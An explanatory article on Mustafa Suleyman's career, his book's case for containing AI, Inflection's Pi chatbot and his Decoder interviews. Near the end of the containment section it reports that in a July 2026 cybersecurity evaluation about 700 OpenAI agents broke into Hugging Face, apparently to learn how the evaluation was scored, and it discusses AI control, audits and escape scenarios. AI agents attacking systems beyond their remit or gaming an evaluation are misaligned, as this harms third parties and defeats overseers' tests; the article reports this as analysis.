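# Mustafa Suleyman on containing AI and on personal AI: The Coming Wave, Inflection's Pi and the Decoder interviews

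## Suleyman, his book and his interviews

Mustafa Suleyman is a British artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneur. He co-founded the research company DeepMind and later the start-up Inflection AI, and since March 2024 he has been chief executive of Microsoft AI. In September 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, in which he argues that societies must find a way to keep control of powerful AI. Earlier that year Inflection had released Pi, a chatbot it offered as a personal companion. Suleyman has also made many public forecasts about AI, some of them in two long interviews with the journalist Nilay Patel on the podcast *Decoder*.

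### Career

Suleyman grew up in London, where his father drove a taxi and his mother worked as a nurse. As a teenager he helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He dropped out of Oxford at 19, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and then went into mediation. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, whose younger brother was Suleyman's best friend. Google bought the company four years later, for $650 million according to UC Santa Barbara's *Everyone will have their own AI soon*. As head of applied AI, Suleyman was responsible for getting DeepMind's research into Google's products. DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019 after allegations that he had bullied employees, and that December he announced a move to Google itself, where he became a vice president. He left Google in January 2022 and in March co-founded Inflection with Reid Hoffman,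 a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher.

Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology in March 2024 and hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff. Patel called the deal a "not-quite-acquisition" in *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*. Suleyman first ran Microsoft's consumer products: the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and the MSN news site. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had barred it from doing its own research into human-level AI and had capped the size of the models it could train. A new contract in October 2025 lifted the ban, and a month later Microsoft launched a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman. By June 2026 he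 had given up the consumer products to train models. He was still in the post on 1 December 2026, when The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) carried his view that companies should not build AI that they cannot align, meaning reliably control.

### The book and its dilemma

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave: Technology, Power, and the Twenty-first Century's Greatest Dilemma* with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and researcher. The book was shortlisted for the *Financial Times* business book prize in 2023. The wave of the title is the joint spread of advanced AI, synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) and related technologies. *A Conversation with Mustafa Suleyman*, ustwo's record of a talk he gave at a London design studio a week after the book's publication, describes these fields as accelerating and converging.

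Suleyman and Bhaskar expect enormous gains from the wave because AI makes problems easier to solve. They hope for progress on climate change and for what Suleyman calls "radical abundance". But they warn that the same tools could help somebody engineer a pathogen or run autonomous weapons, and that AI may come to improve its own design, which would speed everything up. The dilemma, as they see it, is that leaving the technology uncontrolled risks catastrophe, but so does controlling it. Controls tight enough to rule catastrophe out could take so much surveillance, and put so much power in so few hands, that they would be a disaster too. Giving the technology up would mean stagnation for societies that they think badly need what it offers.

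Interviewers tended to shorten this. Christina Passariello, in The Washington Post's *The Path Forward*, put it to Suleyman that we can't live with AI and can't live without it. Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, introduced the book as a case that technology could greatly improve the human condition or bring on disaster in any of a dozen ways. Both summaries are fair, but they leave out that the remedy is dangerous too, which makes the problem a dilemma and not just a weighing of benefits against risks. Suleyman later stressed this danger. Looking back on the book in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, the transcript of his 2026 interview with Patel, he listed surveillance, the concentration of power and wealth, and threats to democracy among the risks he had set out to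 warn about.

Suleyman's answer is containment, and The Coming Wave sets out a ten-step programme for it. He means society's lasting ability to monitor, limit, slow or stop a technology, whereas many AI researchers use the word for sealing a single AI system off from the outside world. He has also used it more narrowly himself. Ahead of a book talk in October 2023, he told UC Santa Barbara that the current model for containment was "red teaming", in which companies attack their own models before release to find out how they fail and what harm they could do. A lasting power to stop a technology would need governments, and probably treaties.

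Suleyman has kept to this theme at Microsoft. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that he called in September 2026 for the top AI laboratories to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

### Personal AI, frontier models and AGI

Suleyman uses "personal AI" to mean an assistant that converses, remembers its user and acts in that user's interest. Pi, whose name stands for "personal intelligence", was Inflection's attempt at one. Acting in the user's interest is the hardest of these conditions to meet, since search engines and shopping apps also serve advertisers and sellers. In 2024 Suleyman told Patel that such an assistant might one day shop for its user by negotiating with a business's own AI. The two would negotiate in ordinary language so that the user could review the exchange and check whether the price was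 good. He also expected businesses to pay for a place in that conversation, much as they now bid for search keywords. He did not explain how an assistant could take their money and still act in its user's interest.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The usual rough measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Suleyman told Patel that his team sorted models into "weight classes" by training compute because size was by far the best predictor of what a model could do, and comparing a model with one ten times larger was not very informative. In December 2024 Microsoft AI was working in the class of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024. Suleyman said then that he would leave the next larger class to OpenAI, but the new contract reversed that policy within the year.

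Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the hardest of these terms to pin down, and Suleyman's definition changed between the 2024 and 2026 interviews. In 2024 he described it as a general-purpose system that learns to perform well across *all* human-level tasks, including physical labour, and said much of his scepticism came from the slow progress of robotics. In 2026, when Patel asked for a tight definition, he told Decoder that AGI is the point at which AI can do *most* human tasks about as well as most people, and he did not mention physical work. The later definition is easier to meet. An AI that could do nearly all office work but no physical labour would arguably qualify under it, but certainly not under the 2024 one, so a forecast that AGI will arrive by some year can come true under one definition and not the other.

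He places superintelligence above AGI. In his 2026 account, it dramatically exceeds human performance across many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself. The singularity, in which a superintelligence improves itself without limit, lies well beyond that, and he called the idea "a little bit too wacky for my taste". His attitude to superintelligence has changed much more than his definition of AGI. In December 2024 he told Patel that he shied away from the language of superintelligence and would rather build useful companions than chase it as a theoretical quest. Eleven months later he was leading a team with "superintelligence" in its name.

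### The two Decoder interviews

*Decoder* is an interview podcast from The Verge, a technology news site. Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, hosts the show. He has a background in law and began his career writing about gadgets for Engadget. Many of his guests run companies, and he likes to ask them how they have structured their organisation and make decisions. When he asked Suleyman, Suleyman described his habit of working in six-week cycles.

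Suleyman did not appear on The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel* in the year his book came out. The Verge's episode list for April to October 2023 includes Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and, twice, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Suleyman is not on that list or the one from then to late January 2024. Patel greeted him with "Welcome to Decoder" in December 2024 and "Welcome back" in June 2026, which is consistent with a first appearance in 2024. Patel recalled in 2026 that they first met on a panel right after the book came out, but that panel was not an episode of *Decoder*.

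Suleyman gave both *Decoder* interviews as a Microsoft executive, so what he said in interviews as head of Inflection comes from the book-tour interviews. Besides Wiblin and Passariello, he spoke to Axios, Marketplace and WIRED, and to the law professor Jack Goldsmith. The conversation with Goldsmith appeared on publication day, 5 September, as the Lawfare podcast episode *The Coming Wave* (Goldsmith and Suleyman, 2023).

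The first, The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, came out on 9 December 2024 and lasts an hour and 17 minutes. Patel opened by asking whether AGI was possible on current hardware, then asked about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, Suleyman's reasons for leaving Inflection, and his much-criticised remark that people had long understood content on the open web to be "freeware". The rest is largely about AI companions and what would happen to delivery apps and websites if people had an AI use them on their behalf.

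The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026) followed on 8 June, at almost the same length, just after Microsoft announced seven new models of its own. It covers the looser relationship with OpenAI, how Microsoft trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, and Suleyman's objection to rival laboratory Anthropic treating its model Claude as possibly conscious. Patel pressed him harder this time, especially on the public's growing dislike of AI and on a forecast about office work that Suleyman had given the *Financial Times* four months earlier.

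### What kinds of evidence there are

The book, the chatbot and the forecasts need different tests. The book makes an argument, so a reader can check whether its parts are consistent, for instance whether the pressures that make the wave hard to stop would also defeat the proposed containment. Even a consistent case for containment could rest on a mistaken picture of what AI will do. For Pi, there is a record of how people responded when Inflection released it, and of what investors and competitors did next. That record is evidence about whether Pi could be a viable business, but much weaker evidence about whether a companion of this kind is good for its users, since people may spend a long time with a product that does them no good.

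Suleyman had money at stake in the book and the interviews. He promoted the book and Pi together, and Fast Company Middle East presented both in a single admiring profile in September 2023. Wiblin planned to ask him how Inflection, the company he founded, would help solve the problems he warned about in the book. Intelligence Squared's *The Coming Wave* lists Bill Gates among Inflection's investors, along with Microsoft and Nvidia, and the speaker biography from The Economic Club of New York (2023) quotes Gates's endorsement of the book. The design studio that hosted the September talk had worked on Pi. When Suleyman told UC Santa Barbara that everyone would have their own AI in a few years, he was predicting demand for his own company's product.

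Suleyman still had a commercial interest in AI after he left Inflection. In 2026 he told Decoder that superintelligence was just around the corner and would be "basically the most valuable technology of all time", while asking Microsoft's customers to believe that his new laboratory could build it. This interest does not make him wrong, and his long warnings about AI include some things that others in the industry would rather not hear. But it is a reason to give more weight to what outsiders can check than to how sincere he sounds.

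Dated forecasts should be the easiest to check, if one uses the original wording. The Windows Central headline *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* is firmer than the interview it reports, in which Suleyman allowed for up to ten years and called categorical declarations ungrounded. In the June 2026 article *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, Okemwa (2026) treated Suleyman's remarks to Patel about office work as a retreat from the earlier forecast. Suleyman told Patel that he had always said "tasks", never "jobs".

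## The case for containment and the questions put to it

### The argument

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue from four premises to a practical conclusion:

1. Useful general-purpose technologies have almost always spread, whatever anyone did to stop them.
2. AI and synthetic biology have features that make them harder to hold back than earlier technologies.
3. States, companies and researchers have strong reasons to go on developing them.
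4. Uncontrolled spread would risk catastrophe, but so much surveillance as to rule that out would be a disaster too.
5. Societies must therefore find a form of containment that avoids both.

A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity, has uses throughout an economy. The book's evidence for the first premise is largely a history of failed bans. Ottoman rulers restricted printing and Japan closed itself to most foreign trade and technology, but both eventually relented. Nuclear weapons come closest to an exception, but they are a poor guide to software because they are enormously expensive, need rare materials and have no everyday use.

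The second premise rests on four features. Asymmetry means a small group can do disproportionate damage with, for example, a cheap drone or an engineered virus. "Hyper-evolution" is the book's term for improvement so fast that rules fall behind. "Omni-use" means one system has many uses. A model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons, and it is hard to write a ban on the second use that doesn't also block the first. Autonomy means a system can act without a person approving each step.

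Governments fear falling behind their rivals, companies expect profits, and researchers win recognition by publishing openly. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that because of these incentives, the whole system "defaults to production".

The first three premises are an argument that containment will fail. The fourth gives a reason to want it anyway, but no evidence that it is achievable. Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge this in their chapter titles, calling the first "Containment Is Not Possible" and a late one "Containment Must Be Possible". Their case that containment is possible depends on the programme that follows the second title.

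### The ten steps

The programme starts with the technology and works outwards to companies, states and the public.

| Step | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Companies and public funders | Pay for an "Apollo programme" of research into keeping AI and engineered organisms under control |
| 2. Audits | Outside inspectors | Test systems, record failures and screen orders for synthetic DNA |
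| 3. Choke points | States that control key supplies | Restrict scarce inputs, above all advanced chips, to buy time |
| 4. Makers | Engineers and critics | Help build the technology, so that safety shapes the design |
| 5. Businesses | Founders and boards | Adopt legal structures that tie profit to a social purpose |
| 6. Governments | National authorities | Hire technical staff, license developers and reform taxes |
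| 7. Alliances | States acting together | Agree treaties and set up international oversight |
| 8. Culture | Laboratories and researchers | Report mistakes openly, as airlines do |
| 9. Movements | The public | Press companies and politicians for change |
| 10. The narrow path | Everyone | Pursue the other nine together, without an end date |

Suleyman and Bhaskar do not think any one step would be enough. Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023) described part of the task of containment as collectively saying no to certain forms of progress.

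Audits look like the easiest first step, but somebody has to carry them out. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he had supported giving academics access to models, but he worried that a doctoral student who learned a laboratory's secrets might soon take a job with its competitor. He preferred the security consultants whom companies already hire to try to break into their systems, because their business depends on keeping secrets and they can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. However, a consultant paid by the laboratory has a reason to please it.

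The business step has a worse record, as Suleyman saw first-hand. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of their sale to Google. Google later announced a nine-member outside ethics board, which had no legal power to block a technology and would see only what the company showed it. The board fell apart within about a week, after a campaign against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. According to Suleyman, Google's parent company Alphabet then became reluctant to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. When Wiblin asked him for a realistic smaller step, he answered, "Well, I'm really stuck." The failed board had far weaker powers than containment would need, and it failed at a company he considered well-intentioned.

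Governments can require companies to take steps they won't take voluntarily, and Suleyman's main proposal for this is licensing. Developers would need official permission to train or release certain powerful models. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he cited aircraft as the example to follow, calling them "unbelievably safe" under a very strict licensing regime. He saw no real harm from AI at that stage, but he preferred acting too early to acting too late. He expected companies to welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of 2023.

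He also told 80,000 Hours that, in the nearer term, he wanted laws requiring companies to declare the size of their latest model and to prevent their models from coaching people in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He wanted AI out of election campaigns altogether, even if voters lost some useful information. He admitted that people could still use openly released models for campaigning, but hoped that a ban by the big providers would at least make it harder and perhaps taboo.

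### Chips as a choke point

AI's supply chain has an unusually effective choke point, a place where a few suppliers can hold up everyone else. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running in the late summer of 2023 and planned to have 22,000 by December. Nvidia designs most AI training chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over any of the three can slow a developer in another country without inspecting its computers.

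In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a weaker version of the H100. Suleyman estimated that the H800 slowed them by 30% to 50%, and said they could make up for it by buying 50% more chips. That would be enough only towards the lower end of his range, since a 30% slowdown requires about 1.4 times as many chips and a 50% slowdown requires twice as many. Either way, the restriction made computing power more expensive but did not cut it off. He expected the next generation of chips, which China would not get at all, to be a much more serious obstacle. He also expected retaliation, and called the controls "a declaration of economic war". Such a conflict would probably make the treaties in step seven harder to agree.

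Some chips also get past such controls. In December 2026 The News International carried a headline about Malaysia asking the United States for a list of importers of Nvidia's AI chips so that it could enforce export curbs. The curbs were evidently still in force, but enforcing them takes help from countries the chips might pass through.

Smaller models are a harder problem. Suleyman pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and that three years later developers were getting similar abilities from 1.5 or 2 billion. He added that the computing needed to run a finished model had fallen hugely, but the computing needed to train one had not. Chip restrictions can therefore delay the first model with a dangerous ability much better than they can stop people from using a later, smaller one. If a developer publishes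 the parameters, anyone with modest hardware can run the model without relying on a supplier that could be pressured.

Suleyman proposed restricting the open release of future frontier models. He thought Meta's openly released Llama 2 had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and he was glad it was out. He worried about models hundreds or thousands of times larger. He believed developers could remove weapons knowledge before release and that others would find it hard to put back, though he wasn't certain. He recalled a critic who compared the whole effort to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He called the rebuttal "absolutely spot on" but said people still needed to have the conversation.

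Suleyman gave Axios a more confident answer. He said that AI runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that the internet is "quite a well-policed environment" even for an openly released model. But policing what people run on their own computers would require the kind of surveillance he warns against in *The Coming Wave*.

Distillation gives followers another way to get around choke points. A developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and gets part of the benefit of the original work. In the 2026 interview, Patel raised the reported use of this method by Chinese companies. Suleyman told Decoder that it was a short cut and that a model trained this way might never surpass the model it learned from. That limit matters to a company that wants to lead, but it does little for containment, because a model that copies a dangerous ability is still dangerous. Choke points can provide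 time, which is their only purpose in the book, but that time is useful only if the other steps make use of it.

### Why expect it to work this time?

The obvious objection to containment is its history, and the evidence for that objection is in *The Coming Wave* itself. Suleyman's best reply is the example of aviation, which is very safe, in large part because of strict licensing.

But licensing helped make aircraft reliable; it did not keep them from spreading. It also helped that aircraft are large, expensive and easy to see, and that a crash ruins the maker's reputation. A small group misusing a model has no such reputation to lose. The example therefore supports Suleyman's idea of containment as the power to monitor and limit a technology, but gives almost no support to the power to stop it, which he also includes. He also told Axios that the spread of AI and synthetic biology was inevitable,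 which leaves containment to govern how fast they spread and what people may do with them. That aim is more modest than the word "containment" suggests, and more believable. Only 19% of the 213 AI experts whom Generation Lab surveyed for Axios were confident that humans would even keep control.

### Warning about AI while building it

Wiblin raised a more personal objection, asking Suleyman whether he was speeding up the race he warned about. In the book, Suleyman calls for ways of "buying time, slowing down", yet Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might within 18 months train a model with 10 or 100 times the computing used to train GPT-4.

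Suleyman said no. He thought the main danger to the state was the spread of power to many hands, and he did not think a training run of that size was dangerous in itself. He argued that others would build the same models if Inflection stayed out, and that by taking part he could influence them. He mentioned the White House, where Inflection and six other companies had just signed voluntary safety commitments. He also promised to step back, when necessary, from two abilities that Inflection was not working on. One was recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites and retrains itself, and the other was autonomy, in which it sets its own goals and acts without human oversight.

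This reply is weaker than it sounds. In the same interview he predicted that openly available models would stay two to three years behind the frontier. If so, each advance at the frontier also means that everybody gets the same capability sooner, and training cannot be as separate from the spread of power as he claims. His point that one company's restraint would change little was plausible for a firm of 40 people. But every laboratory can make the same argument, and the third premise of his own book explains why they all do.

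The promise to step back is the stronger part of his answer because outsiders could in principle check it. In June 2026 he told Decoder that agentic coding, in which an AI programs over many steps, was among the uses that mattered most to Microsoft. An agent that writes software on request does not choose its own goals, so he had not broken his promise, but he was much closer to breaking it than he had been with a chatbot.

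### Who gains from licensing

Licensing could benefit Suleyman's own well-funded laboratory. Large companies can afford lawyers and inspections, and they gain financially from a rule that keeps small rivals or free models out of the market. Discussing his wish to restrict open release, Suleyman told Wiblin that he was in "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but that he still believed he was right and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who did not have an AI company, said he agreed.

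A threshold based on size would spare most small developers. At 100 times the 2023 frontier, it would have covered Inflection early, since Suleyman expected his company to train models that large within 18 months. So this proposal was not an obvious attempt to burden only his competitors. But a high threshold becomes less useful as small models improve, and lowering it would cover the universities and start-ups it was meant to spare. I expect any real licensing law to face this trade-off, and Suleyman doesn't solve it in his interviews.

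### Misuse, and AI with goals of its own

Most of the programme's tools constrain people. Export controls, licences and treaties, for example, restrict who can get the technology and what they may do with it. They are better suited to threats from terrorists or hostile states than to a system that does something nobody asked for.

Suleyman chose this emphasis deliberately. He told Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off for years and that national security officials listened when he spoke about misuse. He placed a model running out of control in the "medium term", by which he meant roughly a decade away, and thought the picture of an AI that deceives its makers and escapes was too human-like. He also expected larger models to be easier to align. Wiblin ended by asking whether ten years was rather soon for such a difficult problem. Suleyman immediately agreed, saying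 that he had been talking about tactics, that the problem was "super critical" and that ten times as many people should work on it.

Events have since favoured Wiblin's side of that exchange. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the evaluation was scored. No terrorist or hostile state had told them to attack. The first two steps, safety research and audits, bear most directly on a case like this. The book puts them first, but in 2023 Suleyman spent most of his interview time on the others.

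### What Patel asked

In December 2024, after Suleyman gave a range of dates for AGI, Patel remarked, "Maybe we shouldn't be working on anything else." He asked how Suleyman could think about AGI and also about launching the Copilot app on the iPhone. In The Verge's *Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser* (2024), Suleyman answered that AGI was not the singularity and that companions were something he could actually influence.

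That reply addresses the fear that everything will change overnight, but it does not quite answer the question. Suleyman went on to say that AI might be able to do most human knowledge work within five to ten years, and the dangers described in *The Coming Wave* require only that many people have powerful tools, not a singularity. His own argument therefore implies that there was plenty to work on besides an app.

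Later Patel observed that the industry had moved from warning about existential risk to shipping products and making money, and asked whether this was because models were improving more slowly than expected. Suleyman denied any slowdown but did not address the shift away from warnings. Neither mentioned the book or containment in that interview.

In 2026 Suleyman cited the book when Patel asked whether political opposition had changed how he talked about AI. He said his views had not changed and that what mattered was governance: who owns these systems, who they answer to, and what can "introduce friction". He welcomed the protests against AI as "the process working as intended", which is close to the ninth step. But the ten steps as a programme did not come up in either conversation, and he named no law he wanted passed.

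### From containment to "humanist superintelligence"

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay with which he launched Microsoft's superintelligence team, Suleyman (2025) gave his goal a new name and described it as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular fields. His leading example was medicine, where a Microsoft system had scored 85% on a set of published diagnostic puzzles on which doctors, by his account, managed about 20% at best. He argued that such a specialised system poses less severe control problems than one that can do everything.

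The essay has a section headed "Containment is necessary", but Suleyman's main concern had changed since 2023, when he worried mainly about people with powerful tools. He now asked how anyone could control a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and wrote that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to manage it "constantly, in perpetuity". He said that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. He also conceded that less safe versions might develop faster, a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve.

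*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft was ready to put human control ahead of maximum capability. The promise to specialise has been harder to recognise in the company's products. Suleyman told Decoder that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was a general-purpose model and that he was pursuing "the absolute frontier", and he defined a superintelligence as a general-purpose learner. If humanist superintelligence is safer because it is narrow, a general-purpose model needs some other safeguard.

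Microsoft AI published its proposed safeguard, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in draft on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code runs to 37 pages and that Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Herrera described a clear chain of command and a set of constraints, with human control at the centre.

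Suleyman was also contrasting himself with Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude discusses the model's possible welfare. He warned that training a model this way could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

Gibson (2026) noted in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the Code applies to the models Microsoft builds in-house. This narrows its reach, because Suleyman had told Decoder in June that OpenAI's models were powering most of what Microsoft does. Microsoft can also rewrite the Code, which is still a draft.

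His call that month for laboratories to coordinate went further, because it would have let outsiders see how capable each company's models were. He was reviving the audits of step two, which still faced the old difficulties. Suleyman told Herrera that the industry still had to find a neutral third party, decide what a permanent inspector inside a laboratory would do, set a timetable and settle the details with regulators. He would not say whether Microsoft was joining any safety pact.

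Competition law may also stand in the way. AI executives have suggested that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to join the push to slow AI development, citing liability and competition, and that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit were making a similar argument against four of his rivals. The suit brought before the courts the incumbents' conflict of interest that Suleyman had admitted to in 2023.

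Suleyman was blunter on 30 November 2026, when he told an Axios interviewer that companies that cannot align their AI should "stop entirely", as The News International reported. *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, had already reported a similar pledge about Microsoft's own systems. Making alignment a condition of building a model at all was a larger change from his position in 2023, when he saw no danger in training a model 100 times larger than GPT-4.

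No law or treaty holds Microsoft to this. In the reported remarks, he did not name a test for deciding that a model cannot be aligned, or anyone outside the company who would apply it. A strict reading would be very demanding, since a year earlier he had written that nobody could yet say how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, and he was leading a team to build one.

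## Pi: what Inflection built and what became of it

### An AI in everyone's corner

Inflection released Pi on 2 May 2023, four months before *The Coming Wave* came out. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote that each of us would soon have "a supportive and empathetic personal AI" to help with learning, planning and getting things done. Suleyman gave his reason in *Will Everyone Have a Personal AI?*, a No Priors podcast interview from the week after the launch. He expected businesses, governments, political campaigns and influencers to have AIs that would sell or persuade on their behalf, so people dealing with them would need an AI on their own side.

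Pi was eventually meant to act for its users as well. Suleyman gave Greylock, the venture capital firm that incubated Inflection, the example of a delayed flight. A future Pi would detect the delay in advance, find a better route, negotiate a credit with the airline's AI and book a hotel.

In 2023 Pi could only talk. Suleyman told Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, that carrying out tasks was a "secondary phase". He started with conversation because of his time at Google, where he had worked on LaMDA, an early conversational model, and failed to persuade the company to launch it. He told No Priors that LaMDA had lacked feedback from users, and a chatbot that people enjoyed talking to would supply plenty of it.

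### How Inflection made Pi

Inflection trained its own language models. It trained the first, Inflection-1, on thousands of Nvidia H100 chips, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-1* (2023). A model at that stage can continue a piece of text but has no consistent manner, so Inflection trained it further on comparisons. The company showed Pi several answers to the same question, some from people and some from other versions of the AI. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, and in some cases millions, Pi learned which kinds of answer its makers preferred.

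OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in a broadly similar way, and Pi was different mainly because Inflection preferred different answers. Suleyman's team had decided that a good conversation partner reflects back what you have said, adds something new and asks a question. When Kahn mentioned upcoming deadlines, Pi replied, "Yikes! Deadlines can be so stressful," asked him about them and offered to help him plan the work. Hoffman told VentureBeat that when he asked Pi how to help a friend, it said that this must be hard for the friend, then asked how the friend would most want him to be present.

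This manner was less useful to someone who wanted an answer. In Konrad's *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, a reporter asked Pi how to tell a boss about plans to quit, and Pi asked whether the reporter was sure. When pressed on how much notice to give, it suggested checking the contract and the company's policies. Konrad thought Pi could seem "relentlessly bland", but that leaving such decisions to the user was probably for the best.

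Pi also kept the last 100 turns of conversation with a logged-in user, even if the user moved from the website to WhatsApp, while ChatGPT at the time started afresh with every new chat. By design, Pi would not write code, school essays or long lists. It also turned down romance, told users that it was not a therapist, and directed people who seemed to be at risk to professional help. Suleyman hoped that a narrower product would be "a little bit more safe". Even with these limits, Pi made factual errors. After Konrad's article came out, it told two of his colleagues that he was John Carreyrou, the reporter who investigated the blood-testing company Theranos.

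The last difference was Inflection's legal structure. It was a public benefit corporation, so its directors had to balance the shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its work affected. *The Coming Wave* recommends this kind of structure in its fifth step. Suleyman told Greylock that the structure was experimental and would not solve every problem.

Some of these differences had faded within a year. The table gives Inflection's own account of its models, from *Inflection-2* (2023) and *Inflection-2.5* (2024).

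| Model | Announced | Training | Inflection's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | About 4% of GPT-4's training compute | About 72% of GPT-4's average performance |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | About 10²⁵ operations, on 5,000 H100 chips | Second most capable language model in the world |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | 40% of GPT-4's training compute | Over 94% of GPT-4's average performance |

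With Inflection-2.5, the company advertised Pi's coding and mathematics, and suggested using it to revise for a biology exam or draft a business plan. These were close to the jobs Suleyman had boasted Pi would not do. Meanwhile OpenAI had begun testing a memory feature in ChatGPT, so Pi and its much larger rival were becoming more alike.

### Money and users

Inflection raised $225 million in its first round, in 2022, and another $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia, Gates and Hoffman. Much of the money was for chips. The company wanted far more than it needed to run a chatbot, because it planned to train frontier models.

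Inflection first published user figures for Pi on 7 March 2024. Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users, who had exchanged more than four billion messages with it. About 60% of the people who talked to Pi in a given week came back the following week. Suleyman told Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024) that the number of users had been growing by about 10% a week for two months, a rate that would more than double it in that time. ChatGPT had reached 100 million weekly users the previous November. Inflection had raised roughly $1,500 per daily user of Pi, none of whom paid to use it.

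All of Pi's figures came from the company. SiliconANGLE (2024) and other outlets repeated them without measuring anything themselves. The closest thing to an outside check came from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Reuters' *UK clears Microsoft's partnership with Inflection AI* (2024) reported the CMA's finding that Inflection had a small share of UK visits to chatbots and AI tools and, unlike its rivals, had not significantly grown or kept its user base. The finding is compatible with two months of fast growth worldwide, but it makes a lasting boom look unlikely.

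The best-known figure for Pi's use is the 33-minute session. In December 2024 Suleyman told The Verge that the average voice session with Pi had lasted 33 minutes a day, citing this as proof of "unbelievable engagement". In March, Inflection had given 33 minutes as the length of an average conversation, without mentioning voice. Either the company had two similar figures or he misremembered what the number measured. A few very heavy users can also raise an average. Sean White, who succeeded Suleyman as Inflection's chief executive, told Axios that some people sent many messages a minute for hours at a time (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024).

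Even if accurate, the 33-minute figure Inflection was proud of would not show that Pi was good for anyone. Suleyman once spent 30 minutes using Pi to diagnose and fix his espresso machine, but someone else might spend the same half hour with Pi to avoid phoning a friend. Inflection published no measure that would distinguish the two, such as whether users felt less lonely after a month. At the launch, Hoffman had warned in an interview with Greylock that designing Pi to get people to spend as much time with it as possible "could be a misalignment", and said that five minutes of use would be great if they helped.

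### The move to Microsoft

Microsoft announced its deal with Inflection on 19 March 2024, twelve days after Inflection published its user figures. Fortune put Inflection's valuation at $4 billion and cited reports that Microsoft was acquiring no shares or intellectual property, though Microsoft did get a licence. ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’* put the reported value of the deal at about $650 million, less than half of what Inflection had raised. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, said that all the investors would have "a good outcome".

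The CMA's summary decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, concluded that hiring the team, together with the related arrangements, counted as a merger under UK law even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024. Pi was too small for its weakening to matter much to the market, so the CMA saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

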